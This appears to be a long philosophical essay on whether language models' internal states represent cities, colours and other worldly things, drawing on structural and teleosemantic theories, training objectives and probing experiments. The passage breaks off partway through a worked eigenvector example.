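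Structure can sometimes supply a missing pairing between a vehicle and what it represents. If we add an unlabelled dot to a map, its position among the labelled dots determines which place it stands for. A new place cell that never responded to any location directly could represent one because of its connections with other cells. In both examples, however, most of the other vehicles already have content. A language model may represent a rarely mentioned village in this way, but the model's first contents can't arise like this.

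The circuit's sensitivity to "higher than" doesn't rule out the match with the towns' alphabetical order, because that match involves the same relation among the activations. Changing a town's name or the road's route would show which match explains the van's success. If Barton were renamed Zelby and its button relabeled, the alphabetical match would be imperfect, but the van would drive as well as before. If instead the road were rerouted to reach Corley before Barton, the alphabetical match would still be perfect, but the van would set off the wrong way whenever it traveled between those two towns. The alphabetical match accompanied success only because the towns' alphabetical order agreed with their order along the road. A program that sorts files by town name could use the same activations for their alphabetical match instead.

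The requirement that no other correspondence explains the success is especially important for models trained only on text. As Williams points out, a model's states might match relations among colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which in turn match those relations. If the model's success depends directly on the statistics, its match with the colours is incidental, like the van's match with the alphabet.

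A looser match can be a better candidate for content than a closer one. Suppose the pattern of connections among a rat's place cells happened to mirror differences in light more exactly than it mirrored distances. Distance would still be the better candidate, because how far the rat has to run affects how soon it gets to the food. Differences in light would matter only insofar as they correlated with distances.

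### Whether a similarity can cause anything

According to Lee and Calder, most structural theorists agree on three points: a system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on the degree of resemblance. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski interpret this last dependence as causal. An obvious objection is that similarity is an abstract relation between two things that may be miles apart, whereas electrical signals inside the van turn its wheels.

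Gładziejewski and Miłkowski respond with the interventionist account of causation, on which one factor is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. In the van, the activations' similarity to the road passes this test. If we swap the activations for Barton and Corley, the van gets only 10 of the 12 journeys right. If we swap those for Ashby and Denby, it gets 2 right, because this reverses the order of five of the six pairs.

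The score depends on the match between the unit's activations and the road, not on either alone. If we keep the original activations but reroute the road so that it reaches Corley before Barton, the van again gets 10 journeys right. If we also exchange the activations for Barton and Corley, it gets all 12 right.

We can use the same method to find out which similarity matters. Changing Denby's activation from 0.9 to 0.7 improves the match with distance but leaves the score at 12, so the van exploits order and not distance. Distance would also matter if the van loaded fuel in proportion to the difference between the two towns' activations, with enough for 10 km per 0.2. With Denby at 0.9, the van would load enough fuel for 20 km to drive the 10 km from Corley to Denby. Changing Denby's activation to 0.7 would correct this.

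However, the match between the activations and the road explains only why the van's movement takes it towards its destination. It doesn't explain the movement itself, because the wheels would turn in the same direction without the match. Similarity therefore has a causal role only if there is some fact about which outcomes count as success.

### Whether use leaves structure with nothing to do

If success matters so much, perhaps function fixes content and structure plays no part. Shea himself raises this objection to Millikan's theory, using an imaginary version of the honeybee's dance. The bees signal how far away nectar is by the number of waggles. One waggle stands for 300 m, two for 150 m and three for 100 m, so the distance is 300 m divided by the number of waggles. Suppose the bees had instead evolved to fly 75 m after one waggle, 300 m after two and 60 m after three. If there had been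 nectar at those distances often enough, this jumbled code would have helped them survive just as well. Millikan's theory would then have assigned those distances to the dances as their contents, so the orderly pattern isn't what gives a dance its content.

The objection does not apply to Shea's account, even though that account also relies on function. A bee in the example responds to one dance at a time, whereas the van's circuit compares two activations, so it stops working properly if the activations are jumbled. A van could do without the orderly structure only if it worked in some other way, such as by looking up each journey in a table with 12 entries like "Ashby to Corley: forward".

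The two vans differ in what they need when someone builds a fifth town, Elmby, 10 km beyond Denby. The table needs eight new entries, but the comparison circuit can stay as it is, provided that Elmby's activation is above 0.9. With 100 towns, the table would need 9,900 entries. The structure therefore explains how a single mechanism can handle so many journeys, including new ones, which the van's function alone can't explain.

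Function is still essential, because it makes the order of the towns along the road the relevant relation. This may disappoint a strong structuralist, but Shea is a moderate who allows correlations to ground content as well. The reply also makes the verdict depend on how a system works inside. A language model that looked up stored facts about pairs of cities might answer the same questions as one that compared their vectors, but only the second would exploit the match. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by changing the vectors and seeing how this affects the answers.

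### Whether simple detectors also qualify

Structural accounts are attractive partly because they seem to meet William Ramsey's demand to explain why something counts as a representation. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), argues that structural accounts don't do this, because some simple detectors, which he calls receptors, also qualify as structural representations.

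A receptor is a state that reliably correlates with some condition and is part of a system for that reason. One of Facchin's examples is the firing pin of a gun. If the pin is touching the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because of this connection. But nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. It merely passes an effect from one part of the gun to another, and Facchin thinks the metal strip in a thermostat does the same. If we counted every such part as a representation, almost any device that responds to its surroundings would contain representations, and calling them that would not help us understand how the device works.

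Facchin then considers the structural account he takes to be the most demanding, which Gładziejewski developed and from which Lee and Calder take their four conditions. He argues that some receptors satisfy every condition, including offline use and detectable error. He concludes that if receptors merely pass on effects, structural representations may do no more than that. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, by contrast, argue that detectors only react to what is present, whereas a structural representation allows the system to start and guide a process from within. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin describes a debate over whether structural representations differ from indicators, which are much the same as receptors.

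Shea's account excludes some detectors that a looser account would count as structural representations. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, he distinguishes structural representations from organised families, in which similar vehicles have similar contents. If a neuron's firing rate represents the number of items in view, for example, similar rates represent similar numbers. The curvatures of a thermostat's strip form an orderly series in the same way. But the strip has only one curvature at a time, and the thermostat doesn't compare it with any other, so the strip isn't a structural representation.

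A small change would make such a detector qualify, though. Suppose a greenhouse has one metal strip inside and another outside, and each curves more as it warms. A switch opens a vent whenever the inner strip is more curved than the outer one. The switch responds to a relation between the strips that mirrors the relation "is warmer than", and the greenhouse stays cool because of the match. If a designer gave this system the task of keeping the greenhouse cool, it seems to satisfy all three of Shea's conditions. So the critics appear to be right that exploited correspondence can occur without anything distinctively mental.

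This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the account to explain what sets minds apart. It is less serious for the question of whether a language model's states are about cities, since having content doesn't require having a mind. But the greenhouse example does show that a positive answer would be modest, because a model that exploits a match with the world's cities would have something in common not only with a rat that plans a route but also with a greenhouse that opens its own vent.

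### Whether content is only a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that the computations inside a system are objective facts about it, but she regards the content of its states as a pragmatic gloss that researchers add because it suits their explanatory interests. In a commentary on Shea's book, she argues that his account has a pragmatic element too. A state bears many objective relations to the world, and on her view our interests lead us to pick out one of them as directly explaining success.

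Shea replies that causes determine which correlation matters. Suppose a place cell is active when a rat is at a particular location, where there is a little black dot on the floor and the rat can see certain landmarks at certain angles. The cell's activity correlates with the location, the dot and the arrangement of landmarks. But setting off in a particular direction gets the rat to the food because of where the rat is, not because of the dot. An explanation could mention the dot only if it added that the dot makes the location more likely. Shea compares this to weighing things. Larger objects tend to be heavier, but their mass tips the scales, not their volume, whatever our interests are.

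He concedes that causes don't always select a single content. When a frog catches a fly, it may be unclear whether the frog survived because it caught a fly or because it caught a flying nutritious object. But the fly's being black clearly didn't help the frog survive. Similarly, the road, not the alphabet, affected whether the van set off in the right direction. But if the order of the towns always matches the order of their road signs, it might be unclear which of the two the van's activations represent.

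Egan also argues that we can explain behaviour by citing correlations between internal states and distant conditions, without mentioning content. Shea answers that such correlations may explain how an organism reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. On his view, content depends on a combination of correlations or correspondences, internal processing, and what stabilised the behaviour. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, a review of Shea's book, says that one of his major aims is to explain content in other terms without making it redundant.

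Someone could still describe that whole cluster without using the word "represents", but this wouldn't make content depend on our interests. "Erosion" is likewise short for many facts about water and rock, and whether a valley has eroded doesn't depend on who is asking.

Rupert thinks the emphasis on success is a mistake. Psychologists have found, for example, that if people see the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, they are more likely to write "lamp" when listing pieces of furniture. An explanation may well appeal to representations, but writing "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure. The same is true of ruffling someone's hair in passing or throwing a broken can-opener across the room. Rupert argues that cognitive science explains why people behave in distinctive ways, just as meteorology explains hurricanes without treating them as failures.

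Rupert suggests that much of Shea's framework could work without the idea of success. We could still fix content by asking what caused a pattern of behaviour to become stable. If the van's owners kept the comparison circuit and scrapped several others, the explanation would include the order of the towns along the road, whether or not we called any journey a success. Some such fact about the system's history or design has to select a relation among the things, because sensitivity to the activations alone is compatible with all 24 assignments.

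## What counts as success for a language model

The van has a clear task, since on every journey it either sets off towards the right town or doesn't. A language model's task is harder to identify. If a model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, its answer is true, but it is also a word that very often follows that question in human writing. We can't tell from the answer alone which of these makes it a success.

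Williams uses an imaginary case to separate naming capitals correctly from predicting what people write. Suppose Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Hardly anyone hears about it at first, so most people still finish the sentence "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, so it does the same. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to name capitals correctly, but as good as before if its task is to predict what people write.

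Suppose that relations among the model's states mirror the relation between countries and their capitals. After a country moves its capital, the states match the world a little less well, but they match people's writing as well as ever. The poorer match with the world explains a new error if the model's task is to name capitals, but there is no error to explain if its task is to predict what people write. We need to know the task before we can say which match explains the model's success, and we can't just choose the task that suits us, because grounded content is supposed to be independent of interpreters.

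### What each stage of training rewards

Following Shea, Williams uses the model's history to identify its task. On this view, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilise the behaviour that produces it. A frog's habit of snapping at flies was stabilised mainly by evolution, but a language model's behaviour is stabilised by training, so we have to ask what causes the weights to change at each stage of training.

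In pre-training, the loss for each prediction is

−log P(actual next token | preceding tokens).

The only fact about the world that enters this formula directly is which token came next. Suppose that after the move, the training text contains our sentence about Poland 100 times, with 97 ending in "Warsaw" and 3 in "Kraków", counting each name as one token. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.97 and "Kraków" 0.03 has an average loss of about 0.13. A model with those probabilities reversed favours the right capital, but its average loss is 3.40, and further training would push it back towards "Warsaw". Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. Pre-training favours true sentences only because they are often probable.

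Tuning with human feedback can penalise a sentence for being false even if it is the most probable continuation. Developers may ask raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless an answer is, and these judgements depend on what the answer means. Williams argues that the truth of a model's answers can then partly explain its dispositions, so that giving true answers becomes one of its tasks. Raters also reward other things, such as politeness and a clear layout, so truth won't explain everything that tuning changes. But a base model and a chatbot built from it may have different tasks even though their weights are very similar.

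### A worldly step inside a text-prediction task

Even if a base model's task is to predict text, its states could be about something other than text. A part of a system can contribute to the whole system's task by tracking something else. When a rat's task is to reach food, for example, its place cells contribute by representing places.

Suppose someone builds a machine to predict the figures in tomorrow's newspaper tide table, and one of its wheels turns in step with the moon. The machine succeeds only if its figures match the printed ones, so a misprint makes it fail even when the wheel is in the right position. The wheel still helps because it matches the moon, and the predictions get worse if it slips. A different machine might do equally well by storing old tables and finding the one that best continues the figures from the last few days. Both machines have the task of predicting text,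 but only the first does it by keeping track of the moon.

Williams describes a similar possibility for language models. If a passage is in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, a base model might first work out the true capital of Turkey and then predict that the speaker will say "Istanbul". The output would be false but a good prediction, and an accurate intermediate step would have helped produce it. The model might instead rely directly on how often the names of countries and cities occur together. We can't tell which method it uses just from knowing that its task is prediction, so Williams proposes to alter each match and compare the effects.

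Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training sometimes favours the worldly step because there are far more ways to describe the world than there are facts to describe. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 ways of saying what a country's capital is. That makes 10,000 sentences, but a model that stores 200 country-capital pairs and 50 sentence patterns has only 250 items to learn. They connect this reduction with the mathematical result that minimising the prediction loss is equivalent to compressing the text as far as possible. They claim that the best compression of text about a structured domain will reflect the causes that produced the text.

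Storing the 200 pairs does save space, but that doesn't show whether they represent countries and cities or only their names. A list linking Poland with Warsaw is as long as one linking the word "Poland" with the word "Warsaw". Saving space is a reason to store something more general than whole sentences. It would be a reason to represent the world only if the world's structure predicted text better than any equally compact summary of the text itself.

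That condition is most plausible for games. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations encode whether each square is the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When researchers altered the encoded state of one square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole position, so keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the transcript. Ordinary text has no such strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pre-training can produce world-involving functions in limited domains.

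They make a similar suggestion about examples in a prompt. If a user lists several colour words with their red, green and blue values and then asks for the values of "cyan", the model may in effect take on a temporary task in which success depends on colours. This case is less convincing than Othello because people also write down the values of named colours, so the model may produce the right numbers just by predicting text well.

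### The Vector Grounding Problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière call a modern version of Harnad's puzzle about the Chinese dictionary, with vectors in place of symbols, the Vector Grounding Problem. In their solution, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The selection requirement is harder for a language model to meet, because pre-training seems to select only for information about tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it is supposed to achieve by doing so. An ultimate function, such as describing things accurately, can involve the world.

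Their clearest example is a model that developers tune only for factual accuracy. Judges choose the answer in each pair that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. Internal states that help the model give true answers persist because they do so, and thereby acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. The model needn't be reliable, since its states can have this function even if they sometimes fail to perform it and the model invents facts. The theory concerns information more than structure, but a structural theorist who needs a task function for a language model could adopt this part of it.

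Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has intentionality, the property of being about something, because models are impressive mainly due to pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since many simple organisms have contentful states, and that a small change in training can introduce a new standard of correctness.

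This answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but there is a related difficulty about which states tuning selects. Llama-2 had its rough map of the world before any human feedback. Tuning might give an existing structure a new function, much as evolution seems to have adapted feathers to flight after they had served other purposes. But tuning usually includes a penalty for departing from the base model. In a simple form, the developers maximise

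average reward − β × D(tuned model, base model),

where D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved and β sets the strength of the penalty. A state might survive tuning because it helps to earn the reward, or because the penalty favours the outputs that already depended on it. Only in the first case has tuning selected it for tracking the facts. To credit Llama-2's map with a function from tuning, we would need some reason to think that tuning would have changed the map if it had led to false answers.

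### Truth or what the raters believe

In the Polish example, the raters might not have heard about the move either, in which case they would reward the false answer "Warsaw". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, draws a general conclusion of this kind from teleosemantics, the family of theories that ties content to biological or learned function. It argues that activation vectors in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and annotations. It adds that a system can be competent about the world, at least as far as understanding goes, without its states being directed at the world.

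The rival tasks give different verdicts on the answer "Warsaw" as the news spreads.

| Task | Just after the move | Once raters know, while most text is old |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people write | Success | Success |
| Give the answer that raters believe | Success | Failure |
| Give the true answer | Failure | Failure |

A good causal argument supports the middle row. The reward changes if we change a rater's beliefs and keep the facts the same, but not if we change the facts and keep the beliefs the same. Shea used a similar comparison to show that a rat finds food because of its location and not because of a dot on the floor. Here it seems to favour belief over truth. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise points out that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the text and feedback, and that these people can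 easily distort those truths.

But the same argument would apply to a sniffer dog. A handler rewards the dog for stopping at a package that she believes contains drugs. If she is mistaken, the dog gets its reward anyway. It is still natural to say that the dog's state is about drugs, or at least their smell, because the dog earns its rewards by smelling the packages. This would no longer be natural if the dog had instead learned to watch for a slight change in the handler's posture. If she is wrong about one package in twenty, a dog that follows the smell perfectly earns its reward 95% of the time, whereas one that reads her posture perfectly could earn it every time.

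So to work out what a learner tracks, we need to know what information it has and how it uses it, as well as where its reward comes from. A dog can smell the drugs independently of its handler, but a model trained only on text learns about Poland's capital from the same sort of writing that reveals what people believe about it. Where people share a mistake, a model that tracked their beliefs would earn more reward than one that tracked the truth. Raters who checked answers against an atlas or official records would reduce this advantage, because their judgements would depend more closely on the facts.

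Even if tuned models represent human beliefs, the models' content isn't limited to words, because beliefs are also outside language. A state that represents what people think about Warsaw would have world-involving content, though it would be about people's opinions and not the city.

### Success that nobody has to judge

Some training doesn't depend on a person's opinion of the result. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and robot actions. They argue that at least some internal states in such models persist because they help the system choose actions that have the intended effects on the world.

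Giving a language model a body isn't enough for this. In their contrasting case, SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple steps for a robot. Nobody trained the model further on whether the robot succeeded, so they think connecting it to the robot gave its states no new functions.

Their reasoning seems to extend to models that write programs, although this is an inference and not a claim they make. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list. A computer runs the program on test lists and gives a reward if the results are in order. The reward depends on what the program does when it runs, not on whether it looks like ordinary code or whether a rater believes it works. If the model has a state that tracks the value of a variable after the third line, and training preserves that state because it helps the programs work, then the state plausibly has the function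 of tracking that value.

This argument has two limits. First, someone has to write the tests, and if all the test lists have fewer than ten items, training will reward a program that fails on longer ones. Second, the functions would be about programs, so a model's success at sorting lists gives us no reason to think its vector for "Los Angeles" has the function of tracking a city.

Tools in deployment also loosen text-boundedness. A model with a search tool could find the announcement about Kraków and give the right answer without retraining. Its answers would then depend on recent events, though still through text. But the reasoning about SayCan implies that adding the tool after training wouldn't change the functions of the model's states. Training the model to use the tool, with rewards for correct results, might change them.

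Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the base model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that takes some time to complete. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. If so, evidence that a system with a search tool tracks Poland's capital wouldn't show that the language model inside it does.

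### Whether a borrowed standard is enough

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that training is a genuine form of selection but denies that it selects for the right thing. Teleosemantics became credible as a theory of creatures such as frogs. A frog that fails to track flies goes hungry, so the world that its states are about also selects those states. Training instead selects a language model for producing adequate text. Raters may judge that text for factual accuracy, but the model receives only a numerical reward. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from the raters.

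The sniffer dog example shows that a standard of success set by someone else doesn't by itself rule out representational content. The dog has no use for drugs, and its handler decides what counts as success. But the dog does come into contact with drugs, and Cojocariu also objects that language models have no such contact with the things their words refer to. A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly is removed, whereas a model would respond to the word "fire" in the same way even if every fire in the world were put out. Fires are among the remote causes of the model's weights, but Cojocariu distinguishes this causal history from the current causal connection that makes teleosemantics plausible for frogs.

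Cojocariu illustrates the difference with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly vacuum, and they talk about it differently. The model may keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

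The case resembles the one about Poland, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A frog in a laboratory where only pellets fly past will keep snapping at them, and teleosemanticists say that it misrepresents the pellets as flies. If the model's states have the function of tracking what it is like outside, its advice on Mars is the same kind of error, and error requires content. However, unlike a frog, which can be right or wrong about what is in front of it now, a text-bound model can register a change only when someone writes about it. This limitation seems compatible with having content about lasting matters, such as where a city is. A person who learned the capitals at school and never reads the news is in much the same position regarding Poland.

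Cojocariu's deeper objection is to the idea that grounding is a property of representations. A cat that tracks a mouse is already connected with it, without any representation that could be true or false. A child who has met cats forms a pattern of experience before she learns the word, and then links the word to that pattern. Cojocariu argues that this order can't be reversed, so a system that starts by using words can't work back to the experience. Adding a camera wouldn't help unless the system also learned through a series of encounters that mattered to it.

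This would rule out reference in current language models, but it would also undermine much of the structural theory. If representations don't connect the cat with the mouse, it is doubtful that a map made of place cells connects the rat with the maze. A structural theorist who accepts the account of the rat already rejects Cojocariu's starting point. Anyone drawn to that starting point has a reason to doubt the structural account in general, whatever experiments on language models find.

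### Models of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of science to ask what a language model represents, in the sense that a city map or a scientific model represents something. Such representations allow their users to learn about something else. Ruyant argues that the norms for a representation's appropriate use determine what it represents, rather than resemblance or the intentions of individual users. Someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon.

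The norms of success for a language model come largely from its makers, who filter the training text and decide which answers to reward. Ruyant concludes that a model represents a class of appropriate texts. This class depends on the makers' purposes and values, so it isn't a natural class, such as all the well-formed sentences of English. People who talk with a chatbot are in effect using it to imagine how a suitable conversation would go.

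Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that models represent the world directly:

- Many tokens are only pieces of words, and a piece of a word doesn't stand for a piece of the thing that the word names.
- Developers train the models on text, whereas if they had wanted a model of the world, they would have used data about the world.
- The makers themselves call them models of language.

These points concern the model as a tool for its users, so they are weaker objections to the claim that its internal states have content. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the location of a whole city from the vector for the last token of its name, although that token may be only part of a word. Training on text doesn't show that these states lack such content either. The tide machine's makers could adjust it using only printed tables, and one of its wheels might still work by matching the moon. A model could represent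 appropriate texts for its users while some of its internal states represented cities.

Ruyant's account also leaves the Polish case open, because the makers' norms might require true answers or only answers of a kind they have approved. Ruyant holds that language models don't have the function of tracking the truth, so an invented fact isn't really a defect. But that is hard to reconcile with developers asking raters to mark down invented facts. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text, and if the makers enforce them during tuning, producing true statements could be part of what the model is supposed to do.

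### Identical weights with different histories

If history determines a model's task, two models with exactly the same weights can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and give a version of Davidson's swamp case. Suppose developers train a model, M1, in the usual way. Another model, M2, is untrained, and its random weights happen to match M1's exactly. The two respond identically to every prompt, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that M2's states represent nothing, because nothing in M2's past makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

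An ordinary copy of M1 wouldn't have this problem. Its weights come from M1's training, so it seems reasonable to say it shares M1's history, whereas M2 matches M1 only by luck.

In another version, M2 is pre-trained but not tuned, and by chance ends up with the same weights as the fully tuned M1. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that M2's states could have whatever content pre-training can provide, but not the content that M1's states get from tuning. If tuning is the reason M1's answer about Poland should be judged against the facts, the same answer from M2 might be only a prediction of text.

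Many people will find this hard to accept. Content is supposed to help explain what a system does, and M1 and M2 do the same things by the same internal steps. If M1 answers questions about distances by comparing its vectors for cities, so does M2, and its users benefit just as much from the match between those vectors and geography. It seems odd that we could explain M1's usefulness by saying that it represents cities but couldn't explain M2's usefulness the same way.

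Someone who thinks history determines what counts as success can reply that the shared weights explain which words come out, but not why some of those words are successes. This reply works only if nothing else could determine success. Williams notes that there are alternatives to backward-looking theories of function. A theory might instead define a system's function by what it contributes now. M2 would then acquire the task of giving true answers as soon as people relied on it for them, without any further training. The drawback is that content would change with use. If someone moved the same weights from a question-answering service to a text-compression program, their task would change from giving true answers to predicting text, and what the states represented might change too.

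Coelho Mollo and Millière also reduce the oddity by allowing that even brief further training could begin to give M2 the missing functions. Every real language model has a training history, so we are unlikely to encounter a swamp model. Still, the same change to activations would have exactly the same effect in M1 and M2, so if history matters, we can't tell what a model's states represent from experiments that change activations unless we also know how the model got its weights.

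## The structure of text as a rival to the structure of the world

During pre-training, a text-only model learns only from text, so any match between its states and the world must have come through text. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, and they use different words about December than about August. Text therefore mirrors some of the world's structure, and a model whose states mirror the structure of text will to some extent mirror the world as well. On this hypothesis, only the match with text helps the model predict the next token, and the match with the world is a by-product, like the van's match with the alphabet.

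The two cases differ in that the alphabet matched the order of the towns by coincidence, whereas the positions of cities help cause what people write about them. That difference may matter for what the states represent. Researchers can still test the hypothesis without settling any question about content, because it predicts that vectors recording only co-occurrence should have much the same geometry as a language model's activations.

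### Maps from word counts

Psychologists found geographical information in word counts long before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) studied mentions of 50 large US cities in samples from three newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis, which counts how often each word appears in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear alongside similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan then arranged the cities on a plane so that those with similar vectors were close together. The layout's correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

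These correlations are modest, but the layout used no true coordinates, whereas researchers have to fit a probe to true coordinates. Such layouts give only relative positions, though. Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the layouts couldn't distinguish north from south or east from west, much as distances alone couldn't distinguish the circle of months from its mirror image.

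Text can even yield a map of a place that doesn't exist. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predict the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. Only the layout Tolkien had in mind could have shaped this text.

### The same places with static vectors

In 2021, Bastien Liétard and colleagues reported that three language models were no better than static vectors at predicting the coordinates of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study covered only a few hundred cases and small models, but they didn't try static vectors on their own, much larger data. Barenholtz ran that test in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), using their data on places around the world and on historical figures, their split into training and test items, and their type of probe,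 but replacing Llama-2's activations with static vectors.

His simplest vector for a name is the average of the vectors for its words, so "New York City" gets the average of three vectors. An average can't distinguish two places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. It learns that vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it links with. This entity vector is still static, but it belongs to one place or person. For comparison, he probed the activations of Llama-2-7B and of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model.

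On the full data, averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on which of three standard embeddings Barenholtz used. The table covers only the test items that have an entity vector, and these items are somewhat easier for every method. Cells with two numbers give latitude first, then longitude. To measure ordering within countries, he subtracted each country's average from both the estimated and the true positions and correlated the remainders.

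| Vectors | R², coordinates | Median error | Correlation within countries | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.65 | 150 years |
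| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors equal Pythia's R² for places and come close to Llama-2's for dates, although no network has processed the names in context. But the median error for places is 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Because R² depends on squared errors, the Pythia probe must locate most places much more accurately and get a minority badly wrong.

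R² also mostly measures whether a probe gets the country right. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any probe in the table. Within countries, even Llama-2's estimates correlate only weakly with the true coordinates. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage is mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would also improve, rather than in the finer ordering we would expect from a map.

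One of his controls qualifies this. He removed everything that country membership predicts from Llama-2's activations and fitted a new probe to the remainder. The correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53, perhaps because differences between countries no longer dominated the fit. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what static vectors predict. Llama-2 therefore seems to encode some local geography that a linear method cannot find in the static vectors.

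All the probes failed when the training set left out a whole continent. Across the five continents, the Llama-2 probe had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the entity-vector probe had −0.03 and −0.68, so guessing the average position would have been more accurate in every case. Trained without examples from the Americas, the Llama-2 probe misplaced locations there by a median of about 150 degrees of longitude, roughly the difference between New York and Delhi.

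Barenholtz also looked for the words that give static vectors their geographical information. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west have vectors closer to those of American university names such as "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can use such associations to separate India from California, even though spelling is not a spatial property.

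He found a similar pattern for emotions. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues had shown that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict what a character feels in stories that never name the emotion. On similar stories about 12 emotions, averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A writer who avoids the word "grief" still uses many of the words that usually accompany it.

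Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack models of the world. He says his comparisons can't fully determine whether the language models' advantage comes from a more sophisticated encoding of associations or from something of a different kind. The comparisons also favor the entity vectors, because these come with the right place or person already identified and because the data come from Wikipedia. He tested no transformer larger than Llama-2-7B, and he sets aside experiments that change activations. He concludes that accurate decoding, even on new items, doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from associations among words.

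### Why the months form a circle

If co-occurrence can produce a rough map, we might still wonder why it produces shapes as regular as a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove for static embeddings that such shapes follow from a symmetry in the text. They start with a table that gives each pair of words *i* and *j* an association score,

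M(*i*, *j*) = [P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*)] / ½[P(*i*, *j*) + P(*i*)P(*j*)],

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) are their separate probabilities. The score is very close to the pointwise mutual information in Huh and colleagues' proof, and it is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance would predict.

Training a static embedding is approximately equivalent to finding this table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word. Multiplying it by the table only scales it by a constant factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's size. An embedding with *d* dimensions keeps the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

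Karkada and colleagues then assume that the association between two words depends only on the distance between the things they name. For months, this means that January is as closely associated with February as June is with July. We can see what follows from this with just four seasons. Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for adjacent seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
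|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table has four eigenvectors:

| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

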